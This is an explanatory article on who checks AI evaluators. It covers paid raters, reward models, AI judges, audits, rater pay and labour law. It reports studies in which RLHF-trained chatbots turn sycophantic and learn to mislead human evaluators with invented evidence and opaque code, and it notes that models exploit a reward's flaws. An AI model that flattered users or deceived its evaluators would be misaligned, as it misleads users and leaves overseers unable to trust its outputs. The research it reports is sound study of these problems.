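# Who audits the evaluators: oversight of the people, models and teams that judge AI systems

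## Who judges AI systems, and what are their judgements used for?

An AI evaluator is a person, program or organisation that judges AI systems and whose judgements other people act on. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is not much use as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from one large model at this stage. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

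To train an AI assistant, a developer needs judgements about which answers are good. Later, it needs judgements about whether the finished product works and is safe to release. Five kinds of judge provide these. Raters are people paid to compare, score or critique outputs. AI judges are language models that do the same job. Company test teams are employees who test their own firm's models for abilities, risks or quality. Benchmark makers write the standard tests behind public rankings. Outside evaluators are organisations, separate from the developer, that test its models or review its claims.

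### One rating at OpenAI

Rating is the least visible part of this work, but a leak in September 2026 showed it in unusual detail. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, reported from internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. A reviewer first picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, which comes without the username but sometimes with a summary of that person's earlier use of the chatbot. The reviewer then writes down what the user seems to be asking for, and finally judges the replies. *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) reports that each prompt has four replies, and that the reviewer marks at least three passages in each, gives a reason for every mark, and scores the reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement).

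Under the guide that Cox saw, replies should be helpful and accurate, in a clear, natural and suitably warm style. In practice the reviewers mostly check style. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), they check that the reply answers the prompt and look for "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. A reply that begins "as a chef, I like to" breaks the rules because it claims experience the chatbot doesn't have. Reviewers do not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, presumably because other teams do. The work pays more than $50 an hour, and one reviewer called it very rote and complained that the rules kept changing and often conflicted. A 7 from Project Lily is therefore decent evidence that a reply suited OpenAI's house style at the time, but rather poor evidence that it was true.

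*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have. Raters may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, give independent evidence about some fact, or hold some authority as representatives of the public. The emoji rule is an example of the first role, because OpenAI knows what it wants and the contractor applies it. On Coyne's account, the role also determines what counts as a rating error. Designers can freely overrule a rater who merely stands in for them, but they have reason to listen to one who knows more about medicine than they do, and they cannot treat disagreement within a representative panel as an error.

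Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses human review to improve its models, as it confirmed to 404 Media. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) points to a notice in Google's Gemini that humans review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that contractors help it improve its training data. AI companies do much of this hiring through intermediaries. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, owns Outlier, a platform that pays remote workers by the hour to label data, draft test prompts and grade outputs. Nieman Lab lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Scale's customers. Some of the work comes before any rating. Digital Today, relaying a Business Insider report, describes 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at the start-up Handshake AI who write realistic job tasks for OpenAI's training, in fields from livestock farming to piloting aircraft.

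### From choices to a reward model

A few hundred people cannot score every reply that ChatGPT gives to more than 900 million users, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts and use its predictions in their place. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI may now handle Lily scores differently, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its classic public recipe, which was used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

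They hired about 40 contractors, who read a prompt and ranked between four and nine replies to it. Each ranking provides several preference comparisons at once, which are judgements that one of two outputs is better than the other. Four ranked replies give six comparisons, and nine give 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

To turn choices into scores, Ouyang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every reply a hidden score, r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the gap between their scores:

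P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Take a reply with a score of 2 and another with a score of 1. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so raters should choose the first reply about 73% of the time. With no gap they split evenly. A gap of 2 raises the figure to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these predictions, as Lambert notes, so a reward has no absolute meaning. It can place one reply above another and still leave open whether either is any good. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, at the average score of the sample answers their contractors had written.)

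The engineers start with a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They feed it pairs of replies, one chosen by a rater and one rejected, and use the formula to compute the probability of the rater's choice. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model scores A 1 point higher than B. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the correction to the scores is small. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as large, in the opposite direction. When raters split 73 to 27 in favour of A, the corrections cancel at a gap of about 1, and the scores settle there. Over the whole dataset, this amounts to choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

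Raters sometimes make mistakes, and the basic formula handles these poorly when one reply is clearly better. When the scores differ by 5, it gives a rater less than a 1% chance of picking the worse reply, so a mistaken click strongly affects the scores. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (2017)*, which fitted the same model to people's choices between short video clips, allowed for this by assuming that a rater has a constant chance of error, however clear the better choice is.

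The scores also reflect the preferences of particular people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* points out that the result of pooling comparisons from many raters depends on who was in the sample and how the designers combined their answers, so it is not a neutral human preference. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

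In the last step, the chatbot writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The team subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a chatbot trained to maximise an imperfect score tends to produce replies that exploit the score's flaws. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model had learned a general rule from contractors' opinions of individual answers, and it applied that rule to replies no contractor had read.

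RLHF is now only one part of what Lambert calls post-training, the work that turns a pre-trained model into a product. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the answer and reward the model if it is correct. Tone, tact, helpfulness and the quality of a long explanation can't be checked this way, so training for them still depends on somebody's judgement.

### Rubrics and AI judges

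Increasingly, the judge of an AI system is a language model that uses a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring an output. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the score as a weighted sum, in which each criterion's score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. A rubric for advice on a sprained ankle might give three points for saying when to see a doctor, two for correct instructions on rest and one for plain language. A reply that meets the first and last criteria earns four points out of six.

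An AI judge usually does the marking. A reward model learns its standards from thousands of past choices and outputs only a number, while an AI judge is given its standards in its instructions and can explain each mark. *Rubrics as Rewards (2025)* used ordinary language models to mark replies against checklist rubrics, then trained other models on those scores instead of preference comparisons. This worked clearly better than training on a judge's single overall rating of each reply.

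AI judging is also very cheap. In *Autorubric (2026)*, one of Google's Gemini models marked replies to a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria, and the marks were used to train another model. Five passes through the training prompts required more than ten thousand marks, even with only one reply per prompt, and the judging cost about $12. A Project Lily reviewer earns that in less than 15 minutes. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell. To check how much the result depended on the judge, the researchers had an OpenAI model grade new replies from before training and midway through it. This was a sensible precaution, but it still relied on an AI judge.

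People still choose and word the criteria. Shan and Shao warn that a rubric's wording and format can shift the scores, and that a model in training can learn to meet a criterion as worded without fulfilling its purpose. AI judges also introduce their own errors, including self-preference, the tendency to score their own outputs higher than the quality warrants.

### Judgements that train and judgements that score

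The judgements discussed so far change a model. The same kinds of judge also produce the scores that companies, customers and governments use to assess it. A mistake in training makes the model worse, while a mistake in scoring misleads people about the model without changing it. The same mistake can also occur in both. If raters reward confident answers in training, and they or others with the same preference grade the finished model, the resulting fault will be scored as an improvement.

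The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data also carried out its main evaluation. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the older GPT-3 85% of the time. To address this overlap, Ouyang and colleagues hired separate raters who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is fairly good evidence that the model had not simply learned the quirks of 40 people. It is weaker evidence against an error that both groups shared, since the new raters came from the same vendors. Contractors also put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which the team said was what it really cared about.

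### Evaluations, audits and who checks whom

An evaluation measures something about an AI system, such as how often it gives dangerous advice. An audit checks a system, claim or process against stated criteria, and the auditor is accountable for the result. For example, a test of a model's hacking ability is an evaluation, while an audit would check whether the company ran the test it described, on the model it then released, and followed its own policy on the outcome. Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI* that people often use the words interchangeably, though "auditing" typically implies some independence. She measures independence by who controls which systems an assessor may examine, what questions the assessor may ask and whether the findings are made public. A company's own staff have the most privileged access and the least independence.

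Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to have both independence and access. They define an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous verification by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. Most outside assessments in early 2026 fell well short of that, relying on public information and public products. When developers did give outsiders non-public access, they did so under private contracts and could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some outside evaluators now place staff inside a developer as embedded evaluators, which improves their access but raises new doubts about their independence.

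The table sets out the usual arrangements. Gold items are tasks with a known answer that a manager mixes unannounced into a rater's work.

| Judge | Who pays | What it decides | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | The developer, often through a data contractor | Which replies earn a reward in training; in some tests, which model is better | The contractor or developer, with gold items and by comparing raters with one another |
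| AI judge | Whoever runs the training or the test | Whether a reply meets each criterion, or which of two replies is better | The same people, if they compare it with human ratings or a second AI judge |
| Company test team | The developer | What abilities and faults the company knows of before release | Managers at the same company; sometimes an outside evaluator |
| Benchmark maker | A university, a grant-maker or a company, sometimes an AI developer | How models rank in public | Other researchers, where the questions and answers are open |
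| Outside evaluator | The developer, a grant-maker or a government | Whether the developer's claims hold up | Rarely anyone; Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" |

The problem is in the last column, where most of the checkers depend on another judge in the table. Suppose a benchmark maker publishes a helpfulness score for a new chatbot, based on marks from an AI judge. That judge was trained using the choices of raters, who may have been following a style guide that changed from month to month and left accuracy for others to check. The company's test team quotes the score in its release documents, and an outside evaluator with a few weeks and limited access reads them. Each of them could test the earlier judgements, but that would mean repeating much of the work, so they mostly take those judgements on trust.

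## What do raters' pay, working conditions and legal protections encourage?

Raters usually work for a data firm or one of its staffing subcontractors, and seldom for the company whose AI they judge. On most rating tasks, nobody knows the right answer by the time raters are paid, so it is hard for these firms to pay for correct judgements. They pay instead for what they can count, mainly hours and finished tasks, and drop raters whose numbers look wrong.

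### The chain from AI company to rater

SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, lists 30 data-work vendors that big technology companies use, and links Google and Microsoft to 15 of them each. Some are outsourcing firms, such as TELUS Digital, Appen and Sama, which employ or contract workers to deliver a service to a client. Others, including Mercor and Scale AI, are crowdwork platforms, where a large pool of people work online by the project or task. ICCR, a coalition of investors, says that on a typical crowdwork platform the client sets a price per task, and the platform keeps a fee and pays the worker the rest. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge and their competitors as middlemen who supply credentialed professionals to companies like OpenAI and Meta.

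The AI company has the most direct stake in the quality of the judgements, but it is the furthest from the people making them. A data firm has a weaker stake. It can lose a dissatisfied client, but it is paid for the volume of work it delivers.

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi, supplies raters for Google's AI products. It employs some itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, a research and advocacy group. The report suggests that GlobalLogic may use several staffing firms to make them bid against one another. The firms' temps often get no paid holidays, and their contractors no paid time off, even when ill. Pressure to keep the client also reaches the raters. A worker at Digitive, one of the staffing firms, recalled the head of Google rating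 projects telling staff to cut their times or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet secured the project.

Raters often don't learn who the client is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a Chinese article, follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and then applied to Mercor. An AI interviewed her, and to take the job she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample prompts, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Her managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody explained what the project was for. Work stopped after two days, and a supervisor announced the cancellation a few days later. Her next offer was to rate a chatbot's conversations with real users. She had 45 minutes between signing the contract and the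 induction call, on a Sunday evening, and then worked until she had to sleep.

This secrecy helps an AI company hide what it is training from rivals, but it probably lowers the quality of the ratings. When the rubric doesn't settle a question, raters have to guess what the model's designers would want, which is harder without knowing the product or its users.

### What raters earn

The fullest recent figures for the United States come from the same union report (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Between April and July 2025, the researchers surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance through their employer.

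The hourly figure leaves out unpaid waiting, training and testing. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for the wait. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits unpaid for another eight makes $11.76 an hour overall. About a quarter received no pay for training, and 53% received none for the tests that qualify them for a project. Of the 22 people who had worked out their pay with waiting time included, 73% believed they had at some point earned less than the minimum wage.

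The survey is good evidence that these practices exist at large vendors, but much weaker evidence of how common they are. The researchers piloted it with union members and circulated it on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints probably answered more readily than others. The respondents also include content moderators and other data workers who do no rating. Some of the figures conflict, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 19% in one place and 23% in another.

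Professionals work in a different market, where platforms recruit specialists at $100 an hour or more, according to *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work looks like in fields such as financial analysis and advertising, where no program can check the work. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week.

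An advertised hourly rate doesn't guarantee a steady income. Katya's first project offered good pay but lasted two days, and Bianet describes highly paid experts as expendable.

Kenyan data labellers are among the lowest paid, often earning a few dollars a day. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who annotated pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day and then worked a second job as the hidden human behind AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. Sama, which has an office in Nairobi and has worked for Meta and OpenAI, has faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and the psychological harm of viewing graphic material.

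### Time limits and scores nobody explains

Higher pay alone would not fix raters' incentives, because these also depend on what raters must do to get paid. In the US survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker for Telus described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, with any time beyond the limit unpaid. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the limit was too short. Slow, difficult tasks presumably go to the raters most willing to rush them.

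Some pay rules reward a particular verdict. A former rater for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, described tasks that involved provoking a model into misbehaving and paid only if the model failed within two hours. As the limit approaches, a tester has a growing incentive to judge a borderline reply a failure, and a developer who counts those failures will underestimate how robust the model is.

The firms also score the raters, often without explaining how. Only 14% of respondents called the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. One GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy under written guidelines that did not cover many of the replies she was rating. Another respondent, a business expert, had an answer marked down by a reviewer with no expertise in the subject. Managers there advised such raters to raise their average by completing more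 tasks instead of appealing. A rater who follows that advice has little reason to defend an unusual but correct judgement and some reason to guess what the reviewer will accept.

A bad score can lead to sudden suspension. Of the workers surveyed, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid while suspended. One Outlier worker lost access for three months over unspecified "community guidelines" and got what seemed to be a template reply from support. A friendly manager eventually restored the account, which led the worker to conclude that an automated flag had caused the suspension.

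Google has gone further in favouring volume over expertise. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, until late 2024 it encouraged raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, but it then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This produces more ratings, but some ratings of medical answers then come from people who can assess only the grammar.

### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

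A rater who is short of time and unsure of the standard can easily hand the work to an AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that data firms had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which put the number of people on such projects at more than ten thousand.

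Neither contractors nor the reviewers who checked their work could use AI for their tasks, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers also could not use AI-detection programs such as GPTZero, which their instructions described as unreliable. They looked for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work, and were told to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They were also told not to explain their suspicions to the person they suspected, because that would make later cheating easier to hide. Reviewers posted examples in Slack channels and asked colleagues whether they were AI-generated, and one contractor said the answer was usually yes.

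Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it hires experts for their own judgement, prohibits them by contract from using language models to complete projects, and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One dismissed contractor admitted using a language model and said they had "just needed a little boost".

Nobody has published a rate for these projects. One contractor said "tons" of people were caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 10% and leaves out everyone who wasn't caught. The methods Cox describes should work better on written explanations than on choices, because a rater who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and clicks that one leaves no prose for a reviewer to recognise.

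The best-known measurement of crowd workers' use of language models comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to see who pasted text in, trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. A later experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), found a rate of about 30% when workers were given no instructions about using AI. Asking workers not to use it and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. Neither figure transfers directly to professionals in 2026 who could lose a well-paid contract, because the crowd workers risked little, summarising is an almost ideal task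 for a chatbot, and chatbots have since become much better at the professionals' work.

Some managers have encouraged the practice. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic and a member of the union, said he was instructed to ask Google's Gemini about unfamiliar topics and move on, instead of spending an hour on research. Lauzon was working on Google's models, so his ratings, which were supposed to be an outside check, could repeat the model's mistakes.

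### When a shortcut pays

How often would a firm have to catch people to make honest work the better bet? Suppose a chatbot saves a rater 20 minutes on a task. At $20 an hour, roughly the median for independent contractors in the US survey, that time is worth $6.67. Suppose also that getting caught costs $100 in lost work. If p is the chance of getting caught on that task, the expected gain from the shortcut is

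$6.67 − (p × $100)

This reaches zero when p is 6.67 divided by 100, or about 7%. Above that rate, a rater who cares only about money should do the work properly. The risk also accumulates. At 7% per task, someone who cheats on 20 tasks in a row has a 77% chance of getting caught.

The value of the time saved depends on how the rater is paid. For a lawyer on $400 an hour, 20 minutes are worth $133, more than the $100 penalty, so only a larger penalty could deter the shortcut. A rater who is paid by the task and has more tasks waiting can immediately use the saved minutes to earn more. An hourly worker with an empty queue may just have to wait without pay. Tight time limits make the shortcut more attractive, because a rater who needs ten minutes for a five-minute task would otherwise work five of them unpaid.

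How much a rater loses by getting caught depends mostly on how much future work they expect. The survey's median worker earns $435 a week, and 20 minutes of their time are worth $5. If dismissal would cost them ten weeks' pay, or $4,350, a detection rate of just over 0.1% is enough to deter cheating that gains them 20 minutes. If the project will probably close tomorrow anyway, dismissal costs perhaps one day's pay, $87, and the rate has to reach nearly 6%. A firm that cancels projects without warning therefore needs to catch cheats about fifty times as often to deter them equally.

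Losing an account also hurts less if another platform is hiring, or if rating is a sideline. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes research by the sociologist Ter Hoeven and her team, who classed only about 8% of the data workers they studied as completely dependent on the work. In the US survey, 45% of respondents had no other job.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make honest work risky. If, for illustration, reviewers wrongly punished honest raters on 3% of tasks, the detection rate would have to rise from about 7% to nearly 10%, because deterrence depends on the difference between the two risks. No one seems to know the real rate of false accusations for raters, but evidence from other platform work is not encouraging. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas in which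 nearly a third had lost access to an app at least once through an algorithm's decision, and nearly half of those were later cleared.

The calculation also leaves out conscience, pride in the work and resentment. Many people in the US survey took pride in their judgements, and the 2023 experiment suggests that requests, as well as threats, can change behaviour. But a fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst reply on purpose to sabotage the models, and at other times chose at random. The sabotage wasn't motivated by saving time, so a better wage or a looser limit might not have prevented it.

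### Which rules reach rating work

In the United States, a rater's legal protections depend largely on employment status. Independent contractors have no legal right to the minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation, and federal protections against discrimination generally don't cover them. A vendor's employees have these rights, but against the vendor rather than the AI company. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want AI companies to share legal liability as joint employers and to take part in union negotiations. A Google spokesperson told Wired in September 2025 that the raters work for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those firms are responsible for their working conditions.

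The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers online tasks as well as deliveries, provided that the person works in the EU and the platform organises the work for a client and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The platform can be based anywhere. The directive would probably cover an American data firm's raters in Spain, but it would not cover the same firm's raters in Nairobi. Workers hired through an intermediary get the same protection as those hired directly.

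Several provisions address complaints from the US survey. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers what their automated systems evaluate, which factors count most in automated decisions, and on what grounds they refuse payment or close an account. Only a human may decide to close an account, and the worker is entitled to written reasons if an automated system supported the decision. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, says that platforms may not use automated monitoring in a way that puts undue pressure on workers, which could apply to the harshest time limits.

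The right to reasons is hard to reconcile with the secrecy that reviewers on OpenAI projects had to keep. A platform that used software to flag a worker for using AI would owe the worker an explanation, and a detailed one would also show other cheats what to avoid. But workers can't rebut an accusation they don't know, and wrongful dismissals also weaken deterrence.

For now, most European raters can't use these rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted laws by 1 December, and Lithuania appears to be the fourth, based on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Eight countries, including Germany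 and Denmark, had not published a draft. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026), and the EU's top court can fine those that don't.

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch (2026) calls the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. According to Eurofound's (2026) summary, it covers online platforms and self-employed workers, and requires a way to review automated evaluations and account closures. The treaty could eventually apply in Kenya and the United States, but it binds a country only after that country ratifies it.

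Voluntary guidelines fill some of the gap on paper. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, has published sourcing guidelines for data work, Fairwork scores platforms against five principles, and TechEquity has a contracting standard. These and similar codes generally call for fair pay, realistic targets, clear evaluation and respect for the right to organise. AWU-CWA and TechEquity said in 2025 that no major technology company had put these policies into practice. The unions make similar but more specific demands: pay for waiting and training, quick and independent appeals, disclosure of what the client pays for each worker's time, and freedom to speak publicly despite secrecy agreements.

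Organising has improved pay and conditions for some workers. Google's search raters won a rise in 2023 from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, contractors at Accenture who work on Google's help pages won a contract that bans keystroke and mouse monitoring. Veselovsky's team used keystroke records as part of its evidence to detect chatbot use, so a similar clause for raters would remove one way of detecting it.

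None of these labour rules specifies how accurate a rater must be, what qualifications a medical rating requires, or what a client should do with unreliable ratings. A platform could explain its scoring system in full, have a human approve every dismissal, and still reward raters for agreeing with a reviewer who is wrong. Better treatment should improve accuracy indirectly, by giving raters more time and clearer instructions. The directive's most useful provision here may be a minor one that lets workers take the ratings and reviews they have received from one platform to another. Raters would then have more to lose by cheating, because their record would follow them to the next project.

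## How do raters' biases and disagreements get into trained models?

Even well-paid raters with plenty of time make mistakes, and the harm depends largely on whether other raters make the same ones.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose several people score a reply whose true quality is 5 out of 7. Each score has three parts:

score = true quality + shared bias + individual error

Individual errors differ from rater to rater and average out to zero. One rater is tired and misses a good point, while another clicks the wrong box. A shared bias moves every rater's score in the same direction, perhaps because the reply sounds confident.

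Suppose the raters' individual errors have a standard deviation of 1 and their shared bias is 0.3. The standard error of their average, which is the typical size of the random error left in it, is 1 divided by the square root of the number of raters, or 0.1 for 100 raters. If the true value is 5, their average should therefore be close to 5.3, and the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 5.1 to 5.5, missing the true value. Hiring 10,000 raters would narrow the interval to between 5.28 and 5.32 without reducing the bias.

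In this example, the random error equals the shared bias at about 11 raters. Beyond that, a developer gains more from finding raters who don't share the bias than from hiring more who do.

Averaging raters' judgments doesn't remove a bias that most of them share, even if they work independently, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suspect that stressful working conditions create such a bias, but nobody has tested this yet. If raters' errors are also correlated, for example because they all follow the same advice in a chat channel, averaging reduces random error more slowly. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two raters' errors, averaging 100 raters reduces random error only about as much as averaging nine independent ones.

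### How training enlarges a small bias

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict raters' choices. If raters' shared liking for agreement adds 0.3 to the score of a reply that agrees with a user's mistaken belief, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that they will choose it over a reply of equal quality 57% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons, raters' individual errors average out, but their shared preference remains, and the reward model learns to add 0.3 points for agreement.

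Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens next. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the odds of one reply over another by

exp(β × reward gap)

where β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. Say the chatbot starts by agreeing with the mistaken user half the time. With a gap of 0.3 and β at 1, it ends up agreeing 57% of the time, just like the raters. At β = 5 the figure is 82%, and at β = 10 it is 95%. The raters had a slight preference, and the chatbot now has a strong habit.

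The formula can also favour correction. If raters' preference for accuracy gives the correction 0.5 points, the correction leads by 0.2 overall, and at β = 10 the chatbot agrees with the user only 12% of the time. A preference for agreement therefore makes the chatbot more sycophantic only where it outweighs the preference for accuracy. Strong preferences also count for more than weak ones, so raters' strong dislike of a few glaring falsehoods can outweigh their mild preference for flattery in many other pairs. For example, suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but choose the correction 95% of the time in the tenth. The average reward then slightly favours correction.

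Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the chatbot's. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They collected no new human ratings, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that rewards shape a chatbot's behaviour than that raters' preferences shape the rewards.

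As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. This needs a program that reliably detects such agreement, and a chatbot in training may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

### What raters rewarded in 2023 and 2024

The classic evidence on raters themselves comes from Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analyzed 15,000 comparisons that people had made between chatbot replies. The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's views, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though raters rewarded truthfulness too. No feature changed a reply's chance of winning by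 more than about 6 percentage points. Even an effect of that size can matter, because a 56–44 preference is a gap of 0.24 on the Bradley–Terry scale, not far from the 0.3 in the example above.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference directly, with 266 common misconceptions. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one persuasively endorsing a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Claude 2, then Anthropic's chatbot, scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. The researchers had picked the most persuasive false reply from 4,096 attempts, so this figure reflects how vulnerable the reward model was to persuasive false replies more than how often it would normally favor them.

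Training against that reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, but using it to choose the best of several replies reduced others, presumably because it also gave accurate replies higher scores.

Raters also trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) secretly instructed chatbots to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of the replies themselves.

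| Style of reply | Crowd workers found factual errors in | The researchers found them in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the replies by accuracy in exactly the wrong order. They thought the assertive replies were the most accurate, but these contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this. In a similar experiment by the same team, raters scored more than 97% of planted mismatches, replies that belonged to a different prompt, lower than the reply beside them. The instructions also told raters to look facts up. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their own figures may be somewhat high, but probably not by enough to reverse the pattern.

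If raters miss errors in persuasive replies, training on their approval could make replies more persuasive without making them more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. For the reading task, they used reward models trained on human judgements. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

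Paid evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training raised the share of answers they accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On reading questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

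The trained reading model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often when wrong, so the flawed reward was probably the cause. Three minutes is very little time for a passage of several thousand words, and evaluators with an hour might have done much better. But tight limits are normal in paid rating work, so the experiment is more realistic than it might seem.

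### The GPT-4o rollback

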